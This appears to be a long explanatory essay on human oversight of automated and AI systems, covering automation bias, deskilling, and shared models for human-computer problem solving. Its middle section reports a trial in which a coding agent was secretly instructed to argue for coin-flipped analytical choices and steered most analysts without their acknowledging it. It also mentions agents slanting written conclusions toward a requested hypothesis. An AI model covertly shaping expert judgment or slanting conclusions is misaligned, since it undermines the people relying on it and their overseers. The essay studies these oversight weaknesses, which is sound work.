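Suppose the computer is looking for dangerous faults at the chemical plant, and missing one is five times as bad as shutting down a healthy pump. If the computer's errors are all missed faults and the reviewer's are all needless shutdowns, the reviewer who corrected 50 answers and spoiled 72 does more good than harm, because 50 missed faults are as bad as 250 needless shutdowns. If a needless shutdown were instead five times as bad as a missed fault, a reviewer could improve the computer's accuracy and still do more harm than good.

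Reviewing also takes time. If each of the 1,000 cases takes three minutes, the net gain of 23 right answers requires 50 hours of work, or about two hours per extra right answer. That would be worthwhile for cancer diagnoses but not for spam filtering.

But a reviewer can also help in ways the formula doesn't include. Someone who records false sepsis warnings might notice that the model fails on one kind of patient, and the hospital could then fix the model for everyone.

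These calculations require someone to judge which answers were right. The plant's owners could check how often the operator and the computer each located a leak correctly, because an engineer would eventually open the pipe and look. But if the operator stopped the computer from venting fumes towards the village, people might not agree on whether the operator had corrected an error or overruled a right answer.

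## Does a person who reviews a computer's work really decide?

The arithmetic of review holds only if the reviewer forms a view of each answer, and real reviewers may not. If the operator at the chemical plant approves the computer's diagnosis 200 times in a row, she may have checked it every time or stopped checking after the tenth, and the log would look the same. The legal tests of meaningful involvement depend on which she did.

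### Going along with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Sánchez recounts that researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine. It can cause two kinds of mistake. A pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of a false warning, or miss a real fire because no warning came. The second kind is harder for a reviewer to catch, since there is nothing on the screen to disagree with.

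The clearest measurement Sánchez found comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product but really from the researchers. They made the first 10 suggestions correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
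|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The study was artificial, since no patient's health depended on the ratings and few hospitals would buy a product that was wrong 30% of the time. But radiologists would have even less reason to be suspicious of a more accurate product.

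An average score can hide this problem. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people checked an AI's answers for factual errors, bias and unsafe actions. People working alone judged 62.5% of the answers correctly, and people with an AI assistant judged 61.7% or 64.5% correctly, depending on the assistant. But where the AI was wrong, people caught 36.7% of the errors alone and only 20.6% with help. The overall scores were similar because people with help did better where the AI was right.

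Going along with a computer can be reasonable. Someone who has seen it get nine out of ten cases right has good reason to trust it on the next one. Doctors may also have a legal reason. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this might follow advice she doubts, and training on automation bias wouldn't change her mind.

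### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the classic account of what automation does to the people who supervise it, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can add to its human operators' problems instead of removing them. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about chemical plants, steelworks and aircraft.

Designers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operators keep the remaining tasks, which tend to be the hardest. Their job becomes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

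Even highly motivated people can't closely watch a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. A plant can use alarms instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarms stop working.

Operators who only watch a process also know less about what is going on. Someone who runs it by hand knows what it has been doing and what it will probably do next. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over from a computer in an emergency has to gain that understanding during the emergency.

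Operators also get too little practice. An operator takes over when something has gone wrong, so she needs to be more skilled than usual, but she has spent months watching a computer do the work. Bainbridge warned that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running plants manually, and that their successors would not have those skills.

In Rasmussen's terms, automation takes over skill-based and rule-based work and leaves people the knowledge-based work. But operators learn how pipes, valves and pumps behave largely by doing the routine work, so it is hard to automate that work without making them worse at the knowledge-based work.

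In a well-known example from June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had hardly practised, and work out why their instruments disagreed. One of them kept pulling the nose up until the wings lost lift. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The accident shows how little time a person may have to understand the situation and take over from a computer. It isn't a reason for airlines to do without the autopilot, which had probably made thousands of other flights safer.

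Bainbridge also pointed out that the owners install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check its decisions. If the computer takes into account more than the operator can follow, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

AI agents can put office workers in a similar position. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals the same agent and a data-science test that a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but they finished less. The participants chose how much to delegate, so the study can't show that delegating caused the invalid solutions. People who knew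 less may have delegated more and also made more mistakes.

### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin

In all of these examples, the computer could be wrong and somebody could find out. But often an expert has to choose between two reasonable options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret the results. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether experts really make these decisions.

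The participants were 50 professional analysts who knew how to estimate cause and effect from data. They spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to offer it to every farm or close it. The board would expand the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. But as 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial, points out, the board had not said what it meant by productivity. The analysts had to make four choices before they could give an answer:

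| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield for the money spent on running the farm |
| How to compare farms | See how much farms changed after joining, relative to farms that didn't join | Compare the two groups directly and adjust for their differences |
| Which farms to assess | Those that joined | The whole membership |
| How to weight them | Count every farm equally | Give more weight to farms that produce more |

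An expert could defend either option for each choice. But each choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it above or below the board's threshold.

For each analyst, a coin flip for each choice decided which option the agent would favour, and a fifth flip decided whether it would favour expanding or closing the service. Nobody told the analysts about the flips. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

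On the four analytical choices, the analysts went with the agent's side 86% of the time. This slightly overstates the agent's influence, because an analyst who ignored it completely would still agree with a coin half the time. Suppose that in a share *s* of choices the analyst goes whichever way the agent leans, and that in the rest the agent makes no difference. The analyst will then agree with the agent in this share of all choices:

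*s* + (1 − *s*)/2

If this equals 0.86, *s* is 0.72. This matches the trial's own estimate that the agent's leaning changed the chance that an analyst would choose a given option by 72 percentage points. Unless some analysts deliberately went against the agent, the coin determined nearly three quarters of the choices.

Analysts who had already taken a side were only partly protected from the agent's influence. When the agent disagreed with them, they switched sides 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

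When Herdağdelen and colleagues later asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully reveal its influence.

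The 15% needs careful interpretation, though, because someone who has to justify a statistical method will naturally talk about the method rather than who suggested it. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately, so some may have known where the idea came from and thought it irrelevant.

Knowing more about AI might not make people better at noticing its influence. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately.

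### How strong is the evidence?

The trial's evidence of an effect on the final recommendation is much weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent leaned towards it, but the p-value was 0.069. If the leaning had no effect, a gap at least that large would turn up about 7% of the time, and researchers conventionally require less than 5%. The trial therefore doesn't establish that the agent changed analysts' recommendations by arguing for an option.

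The agent may have had more influence through the earlier choices. In a further analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the four coin flips to predict whether each analyst would recommend expanding or closing the service. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This makes sense if the analysts followed their own numbers, which the coin had already influenced. But the analysis was exploratory and covered at most 50 recommendations, so another trial would need to confirm it.

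Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the most striking result, and it works best before anyone has taken part. The delay is a reason to be more cautious about the borderline results, but it is hard to see how it could have produced agreement with a coin 86% of the time.

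A bigger limitation is that the agent had instructions to take sides. The trial also used a single task with invented data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less of such work. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how much the agent swayed people, but 50 analysts are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

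The trial also supports using the agent. 新智元 reports that another 11 analysts chose to work without AI. According to IT之家, 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in the method or the code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. That is about 6 of 11 compared with 3 of 50. Working without AI also took longer, with a median time of 90 minutes instead of 65. People who choose to work without AI may differ in other ways, so the agent may not explain the whole difference. But an agent could plausibly prevent many coding errors, because it can test code.

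Many organisations would happily accept some influence from the agent in return for so many fewer mistakes, but the Greenfields board would not have known it was making this trade.

### When neither option is wrong

Researchers usually say that people rely on a computer too much if they accept its wrong answers, and too little if they reject its right ones. Both of the analysts' options were defensible, so Herdağdelen and colleagues instead measured deference, meaning adopting the computer's choice, whether persuaded by it or not. They could measure this using the coin, which contained no information about farming and so should not have affected an analyst's choices.

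One could reply that it is sensible to change one's mind after hearing a good argument, and that if both options are equally good, nothing is lost by tossing a coin.

The first half of this reply would be stronger if the analysts had heard both arguments, but the agent seldom explained why a competent expert might choose the other option. In 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. If the coin had landed the other way, the agent would have made an equally honest case for the opposite choice, and the analysts would probably have accepted it.

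The second half assumes that two defensible options are interchangeable. But a cooperative short of land may care most about yield per hectare, while one short of money may care more about what the harvest costs. The choice depends on what the members want, so an analyst could have asked the board or reported the result both ways. Turner sets a good standard. Before signing an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives.

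Many analysts probably had no opinion of their own for the agent to overrule. In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before they had taken a position. Cornelißen compares this with anchoring, in which the first figure that people hear pulls their later estimates towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974. Similarly, Slovic's gamblers seem to have formed their preferences as they answered.

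A confident colleague who speaks first in a meeting can have this effect too. The trial had no group with a human adviser, so it can't show whether an agent is more persuasive than a colleague. But an agent can advise many more teams than a colleague can.

### If every team uses the same agent

When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without telling it which side to take, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. So if many teams use it, it may push them all toward the same options.

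Suppose ten teams study the Greenfields service separately, each using this agent, and each team has an 86% chance of following the agent's usual preference on each of the four choices. If the choices are independent, a team has about a 55% chance (0.86⁴) of following it on all four, so we would expect five or six of the ten teams to carry out the same analysis. A team choosing at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of picking that combination. The real figure might well be lower than 55%, because an agent that wasn't told to take sides might argue less forcefully.

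Someone who read all ten reports would see several teams getting similar results and might take this as strong confirmation. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that such a "false consensus" could even make reviews of AI safety less independent. In a report on its survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic raises the broader worry that AI's analytical choices could influence what whole fields believe about society.

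Agents do not always converge, however. On a question about immigration that many human teams had already analysed, coding agents' methods varied at least as much as the people's had. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) also tested what happened when the instructions pushed an agent to find support for the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but its written conclusions complied almost completely with the instructions. A reviewer who checked only the numbers would have found nothing wrong. Different agents also reacted differently, so a team might catch some of these problems by repeating an analysis with another company's agent.

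### Doctors and an aid that got worse

The analysts could not have caught the agent in an error, because neither option was wrong. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested whether experts notice when a computer is plainly failing. In the study, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI system. Half saw the system's answer straight away, and the other half gave their own answer first.

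The researchers reduced the aid's accuracy over four stages, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

Even with a final accuracy of 58%, the physicians were not simply obeying the aid. By then its advice was always wrong, so they had to reject it to answer correctly, and they did so more often than not.

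But after the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the aid had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed. Many physicians must have rejected one piece of bad advice after another without seeing a pattern. Their trust in the aid fell only slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on the researchers' scale. Hospitals often rely on staff to report faults, so a fault that doctors don't notice may go unreported.

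The physicians who answered first also became less confident in the answers they gave before seeing the aid's, although those answers had not become less accurate. Repeated disagreements with the aid may have made them doubt themselves instead of the aid, but the experiment could not confirm this.

Neely notes that the study tested a single skill in a laboratory, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that most real systems fail less abruptly. In a clinic, a doctor unsure about a heart sound could also order a scan, which might reveal the aid's mistake. But a gradual failure would presumably be even harder to notice than a sudden one.

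### Answering before seeing the computer's answer

Asking half of the physicians to answer first tested a popular remedy called cognitive forcing. This means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept a computer's advice, for example by making them commit to an answer before they see the advice.

An earlier test, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), had encouraging results. In an online task, 199 people had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates while keeping the flavour similar, with advice from a simulated AI. Some people had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who saw it immediately with an explanation, although they still followed some of it. People liked the most effective designs least,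 and those designs mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking.

Neely reports that this remedy, answering first, did not improve performance in the heart-sound study. In the last stage, when the AI was always wrong, the physicians who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's answer immediately. Each group had only 24 physicians, too few to conclude that answering first does harm, but there was no sign of the benefit that its supporters expect.

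The Greenfields trial gives another reason for doubt, since most analysts who had committed to an answer dropped it when the agent disagreed. Committing to an answer makes people think, but it doesn't give them grounds for trusting their answer over the computer's. They need independent evidence for that, such as a record of how often each has been right.

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first or present the best argument for each option, though the trial tested neither idea. The second looks more promising because it would give people something to weigh against the agent's preference.

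### Losing the skill

A reviewer who takes the time to check may still lack the ability, as Bainbridge predicted. The most discussed recent evidence comes from four Polish hospitals that introduced an AI system to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. The system highlights suspicious areas on the screen while the doctor moves a camera through the bowel.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without the AI at the same hospitals before and after it was introduced. A standard measure of quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined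 without AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the 6-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors were all experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

If the drop was due to lost skill, these doctors would now perform worse than before whenever the AI was unavailable, which is worrying. But the study was observational, and other things changed between the two periods it compared. The patients were different, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried.

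The hospitals' results with AI also suggest that another factor affected detection. Doctors who used the AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still fewer than the 28.4% they had found before they had it, although earlier trials had generally found that such systems raise detection. A heavier workload or a healthier group of patients could explain why detection in the second period was low both with and without AI, but the doctors might also have become less attentive even when the AI was on.

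Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may still have been able to find polyps but had got used to waiting for the computer to point them out. That would also be bad for patients, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of ability. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then test them all without it.

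Some abilities seem to fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even if they had rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. The study was small, but its results are worrying for anyone relying on a human to take over knowledge-based judgement.

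Losing a skill does not always matter. Few people can still work out square roots by hand, but they rarely need to because calculators hardly ever fail. The loss matters more if the computer sometimes breaks down or if people need the skill to tell when the computer is wrong, and both are true for the plant's operator.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was too dangerous. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, but operators can still practise diagnosing faults from first principles. The plant's owners could also ask the operator to diagnose a few old leaks every month without seeing the computer's answers, and then show her what the engineers found when they opened the pipes. This would keep her in practice and give her a record of how often she was right and the computer was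 wrong, which the physicians with the failing aid never had.

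## How can a shared model connect people and computers?

In most of the studies so far, a person received an answer from a computer and then accepted or changed it. Some designers think the person and the computer should start working together earlier, while the problem is still being defined. They propose a shared model, an explicit description of the problem that both can read, question and change.

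Suppose the dispatcher at a small electrical firm uses a route planner to send a van to a school, a bakery and a clinic. Each job takes 90 minutes. The planner's model contains the distances and the times each customer is available. The bakery wants its job finished by noon, and the clinic is closed until one. The planner searches for the shortest route that meets these constraints and finds a 20 km route that starts at the school.

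The dispatcher rejects the plan, at first saying only that the school can't be the first job. The reason is that the electrician will have to switch off the power there, and the pupils have exams every morning this week. She adds a constraint that the job at the school can't start before noon, and the planner searches again.

| Order of visits | Length | Allowed at first? | Allowed during exams? |
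|---|---|---|---|
| School, bakery, clinic | 20 km | Yes | No |
| Bakery, school, clinic | 24 km | Yes | Yes |
| Bakery, clinic, school | 26 km | Yes | Yes |
| Any order with the clinic before the bakery | 20 to 26 km | No | No |

The new route is 4 km longer, but nobody has to sit an exam in the dark. If the dispatcher could only have vetoed the old route, she would have had to work out the new one herself, and the planner would have suggested the old one again the next morning.

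### Thinking with a computer

The idea of working on a problem together with a computer is older than the personal computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) describes an informal study of his own working hours. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours making the results of six experiments comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate.

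Licklider proposed that people set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. Computers would do the routine work in between, such as turning a hypothesis into a model and testing it against data. At the time, a programmer had to foresee every alternative before the computer started. Licklider wanted the computer to help while people were still formulating the problem, by showing them flaws in their reasoning or unexpected consequences.

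He thought machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually, and that the partnership might last 10 years or 500. Computers now formulate plenty of hypotheses, so part of his division of labour is already out of date. But the dispatcher's problem does not depend on who reasons better. Even a brilliant planner can't account for exams missing from its information, although an AI agent might find them on the school's website.

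Eight years later, Licklider and Taylor (1968), in *The Computer as a Communication Device*, defined communication as "cooperative modeling", meaning people build, maintain and use a model together. A model in one person's head is rich and flexible, but nobody else can inspect it, and even its owner can't keep it fixed or repeat a run. It also "serves its owner's hopes more faithfully than it serves reason". When everyone can see a model, even as a rough diagram, they can point to the part they disagree with.

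Licklider and Taylor also noted that some disagreements are easier to settle than others. If two people's models have the same structure and differ only in a few values, one person can correct a value. The dispatcher did this when she changed the earliest start at the school from eight to noon. But an electrician could safely mend a doorbell there during an exam. To allow for that, somebody would have to add a new kind of fact to the planner's model, which is whether a job cuts off the power.

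Their evidence was a project meeting held through a computer, with six screens and a shared pointer. They believed the meeting achieved in two days what would normally have taken a week, but they had no ordinary meeting to compare it with. They were writing about people who communicate *through* a computer, but their argument also applies to people working *with* one. If a planner displays only its finished route, its user can't see the model behind it, just as they can't see the model of a colleague who won't explain his reasoning.

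### The customer who wanted heaters

Many AI researchers in the 1970s and 1980s built expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. One of the best known, MYCIN, asked a doctor a series of questions about a patient and then gave advice. Fischer and Reeves (1992), in *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces*, complain that this approach treats the user mainly as a source of data. It also assumes that the user can describe the whole problem in advance.

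To find a better pattern, they recorded conversations in a hardware store in Boulder, Colorado, that stocked more than 350,000 different items. One customer wanted a couple of heaters for a downstairs hallway. The assistant asked about the height of the ceiling, and they agreed on two heaters. Then the customer mentioned that the hallway got so cold because a staircase led up from it to a landing with a cathedral ceiling. This changed the problem from adding heat to keeping it in, and the assistant suggested putting a door across the stairs, or a ceiling fan to blow the hot air back down.

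The customers rarely spoke in complete sentences. They pointed at things, brought in broken parts and cleared up misunderstandings as they went. One assistant slid two washers onto a bolt, with a gap between them, to show where a loop of wire should go. Fischer and Reeves concluded that natural communication, which includes pointing and clearing up misunderstandings, matters more than natural language.

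JANUS, a program for designing kitchens, gives a designer a floor plan to point at. The designer places a sink, a stove and a refrigerator on it. If the walk between the three is longer than 23 feet, the program displays a criticism, and clicking on it brings up the arguments behind the rule. The developers had written fixed explanations for an earlier system, as if each question had one right answer. That did not suit design, where people may have good reasons to break a rule.

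Fischer and Reeves also warn against delegating problems that are still changing, because an intermediary usually lacks the owner's authority to redefine the problem. If the customer had sent a neighbour with a note asking for two heaters, the neighbour would probably have just bought them.

This is one of the better arguments against handing an open-ended problem to an AI agent and waiting for the result. But it applies only when the agent asks no questions, and an agent could call the customer and ask why the hallway is cold. The evidence also comes from people helping people, in a shop chosen for its success. Fischer and Reeves caution that a computer picks up far less than a shop assistant can from a customer's face, gestures and surroundings.

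### A display for faults that nobody foresaw

The same year, Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente, an engineer, turned Rasmussen's account of skills, rules and knowledge into a method for designing control-room displays. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) point out that designers usually list the faults they expect and work out what an operator would need to see to diagnose each one. This approach can't cover a fault that nobody thought of.

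Their alternative is to display the constraints that hold whenever the plant is working properly, because any fault must break at least one of them. A tank of liquid, for example, obeys this one:

change in contents = flow in − flow out

If 10 litres a minute flow in and 6 flow out, the tank should gain 4 litres a minute. If it is losing 1 litre a minute instead, 5 litres a minute are unaccounted for. Either the tank is leaking or an instrument is wrong. The operator can see this even if no designer imagined a leak in that spot, but only if the display shows the inflow, the outflow and the change in the tank's volume.

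Vicente and Rasmussen find the constraints by describing the plant at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical details. The last column of the table below applies the same levels to the dispatcher's vans.

| Level | What it describes | At the plant | For the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Making chemicals safely | Serving customers on time at a reasonable cost |
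| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | The balance of liquid in the tank | Working hours needed and available |
| Generalised function | Basic functions | Storing, pumping, cooling | Driving, repairing |
| Physical function | Components and connections | Which pump feeds which tank | Which van can use which road |
| Physical form | Appearance and location | Where the warm pump is | Where each van is now |

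Each level describes the whole system. An operator can move up the levels to see why a part matters, or down to see how the plant achieves a purpose. The levels also shorten the search for a fault. Someone repairing a television can start with its main functions, find that the power supply has failed, and ignore every component unrelated to power.

Vicente and Rasmussen report an experiment with a simulated two-reservoir process. One display showed only the component settings and the variables that operators had to control. The other added information from the higher levels, such as the balances. People watched each sequence for 25 to 30 seconds, tried to remember the final readings, and said what, if anything, was wrong. They had no training on the system and did not know which faults to expect.

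People diagnosed faults better with the fuller display, but mainly if they were experts in the underlying theory. Those who remembered the higher-level quantities accurately also made better diagnoses, whereas remembering the component settings made no significant difference. People remembered readings less well in trials where the simulated process disobeyed the laws of physics, which suggests they were using the relationships between the quantities and not just memorising numbers.

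This is encouraging for knowledge-based judgement, but the test was short and used a simulation, and people only watched the process. The test also compared a display that had the extra information with one that lacked it, so it doesn't show that five levels are the best way to organise that information. Vicente and Rasmussen add that people may not notice a constraint shown on a screen, or may misinterpret it. McIlroy and Stanton (2015) reviewed later applications and found that designers had used the method on many kinds of systems, though not always in the same way.

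Vicente and Rasmussen left the diagnosis to the operator, but control engineers were already building systems that did it automatically by comparing a plant's readings with a mathematical model. The two approaches can use the same constraints, so a computer could report that 5 litres a minute are missing and the operator could check the calculation on her own display. But she still couldn't change the constraints, which the dispatcher needs to do.

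### Changing the planner's model

In mathematical optimisation, a model has *decision variables*, such as which van visits which customer and when. It also has *constraints* on those variables and an *objective*, such as total distance, that a program called a solver tries to minimise. Liu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop*, argue that many real problems are too difficult to specify fully in advance, so people should be able to change the variables, constraints and objective as they go.

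They describe the work as two connected loops. In the model-defining loop, specialists simplify the real problem into a general model, and the user then fills in the details and adds or removes constraints. In the optimisation loop, the solver proposes solutions, and the user compares them, alters them by hand, or locks the parts she likes and has the solver redo the rest. When the dispatcher rejected the route because of the exams, she went back from the optimisation loop to the model-defining loop.

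Liu and colleagues built a tool for planning electricians' routes. It shows each solution on a street map and as a timetable, which makes it easy to see when a job overruns the customer's available time. The user can drag a customer from one truck to another and immediately see the effect on the distance. The user can also add constraints that lock a customer to a truck or fix the order in which a truck visits two customers.

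Ten people with no background in computing or optimisation tried it on problems with 3 trucks and 12 customers. Even a problem this small has about 44 billion ways to divide the customers among the trucks and order each truck's visits. Working by hand, eight of the ten improved on their starting routes, but none found the shortest. All ten found the shortest routes once they could use the solver.

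The later tasks contained surprises that Liu and colleagues had deliberately not designed the tool for. In one, a customer refused to have a particular electrician. The tool had no constraint for "anyone but him", so most people locked the customer to one of the other two. This worked, but it needlessly ruled out the third electrician, who might have had a shorter route.

In another task, a truck broke down partway through the day. People moved its remaining customers to the other trucks and ran the solver to shorten the routes, but the solver could put customers back on the broken truck because the model didn't include the breakdown. Some people then locked all 12 customers in place. This worked for one person, but for the others the constraints conflicted and the solver found no solution. Nine people produced a valid plan, mostly by alternating between the solver and their own corrections,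 and three gave up on the solver and did the task by hand.

The study had no group that used a different tool, so we can't tell how much these features improved the plans. In the tasks, the solver found short routes that people missed, and people knew that a broken truck couldn't make deliveries. The breakdown also shows that a shared model is limited by the kinds of statement it allows. In this tool, the dispatcher could have put the bakery before the school, but the van might still have arrived during an exam because setting the order of stops doesn't set the arrival time.

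People rated the tool's usability at 91 out of 100 on average, and all of them found it useful to go back to earlier solutions. They found a gallery for collecting alternatives less useful. Most tried to improve a single solution, partly because they were short of time. This is a little worrying if people form their goals as they compare alternatives, although a dispatcher with 12 customers has less to learn about what she wants than someone designing a house.

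Liu and colleagues cite two of their own earlier controlled studies, in which information about the solver's progress led people to trust it too much. People who could alter the solutions themselves had a better sense of when to trust it. They can test the solver's answer by moving a customer and seeing whether the distance goes up, which a reviewer with only an "approve" button can't do.

### When the computer suggests the constraint

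The dispatcher would find it easier to add constraints if she didn't have to write them. In 2019 the computer scientist Jeffrey Heer proposed that people and algorithms share a representation of the task, such as a small set of operations that either can carry out. One of his examples was software for cleaning up tables of data. The user highlights some text, and the program infers several operations the user might intend, such as splitting a column at each comma. It previews the results, and the operation the user chooses becomes a line in a script that they can read and edit.

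A route planner could work in the same way. If the dispatcher drags the school visit from half past eight to half past twelve, the planner could offer several constraints that would explain the move: no school visits before noon, the bakery always before the school, or a fixed appointment at half past twelve. All three fit what she did, but they would lead to different routes next week. By choosing one, she tells the planner why she moved the visit.

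Suggestions also influence what people choose. The analysts in Anthropic's Greenfields trial adopted most of the choices that their agent argued for, and a dispatcher in a hurry might accept whichever constraint is listed first. The choice would at least be a line in the model, where a colleague could find it and object.

### Changing the person's model

Sometimes the computer is right and the person is missing a fact. Suppose a colleague takes over from the dispatcher, sees the 24 km route, and can't understand why the planner didn't choose the 20 km one. In 2017 Tathagata Chakraborti and colleagues proposed a method for such cases called model reconciliation. The computer keeps its own model of the problem and an estimate of the person's. It then looks for the smallest set of corrections, *E*, that would make its plan the best one by the person's own lights:

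cost of the plan in (*M*ₚ + *E*) = lowest cost of any plan in (*M*ₚ + *E*)

Here *M*ₚ is the person's model, and each correction in *E* brings it into line with the computer's model on one point.

Say that the planner's model now contains three facts that the colleague's lacks:

- The school has exams until noon.
- Roadworks add 3 km to the drive between the bakery and the school.
- The school locks its gates at three, which is too early for a visit after the clinic.

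The smallest explanation includes only the exams, not the roadworks or the gates. The exams rule out the 20 km route, and the colleague believes the planner's route is the next shortest, at 24 km against 26 km.

But this explanation fails if the colleague later hears about the roadworks, which lengthen the planner's route to 27 km and make the 26 km route look better again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a stricter kind of explanation, which must still hold whatever else the person learns from the computer's model. In this example, it consists of the exams and the gates, because together they rule out every other route, whatever the distances.

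The method's great strength is that it deliberately leaves out differences between the two models that don't bear on the person's question. A complete list might run to hundreds of items, most of them irrelevant. The method's weakness is that it assumes the computer's model is correct. If the planner had used it on the first morning, when only the dispatcher knew about the exams, the smallest correction would have been to delete the exams from her model. A good system would have to leave open which model is right about each difference and let the person correct the computer too.

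The computer also has to estimate what the person believes. This is manageable for a problem with three customers and a van, but harder for a nuclear plant, where even the operator might not be able to list her assumptions.

### Have computers outrun their interfaces?

In *A Crossroads for Hybrid Human-Machine decision-making*, a 2023 position paper, Wilson, Lakshmanan and colleagues divide the history of computing into two separate strands. One is the growing insight that computers can offer, from expert systems to deep learning. The other is the development of "mutually tractable representations", forms such as interactive charts that let a person and a computer each use what the other has worked out. They argue that researchers have advanced the first much further than the second. For example, IBM's chess computer showed great insight when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it did not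 collaborate with a person.

ChatGPT was their newest example. They thought it presented its output to people very well but was poor at representing people's intentions to the computer, so users had to reword their requests until something worked. They expected this to improve, and it has. Current models can respond with questions, retain earlier instructions and work from a sketch.

The broader complaint has held up better. In later work on medical AI, Wilson and colleagues divide a joint decision into modelling, exchanging and resolving, and argue that the last two need the most attention. A doctor and a computer may each assess a patient well, but they still need a way to compare their assessments and settle the differences. If the doctor receives only a risk score of 7 out of 10, she can't tell whether it already accounts for the symptom that worries her.

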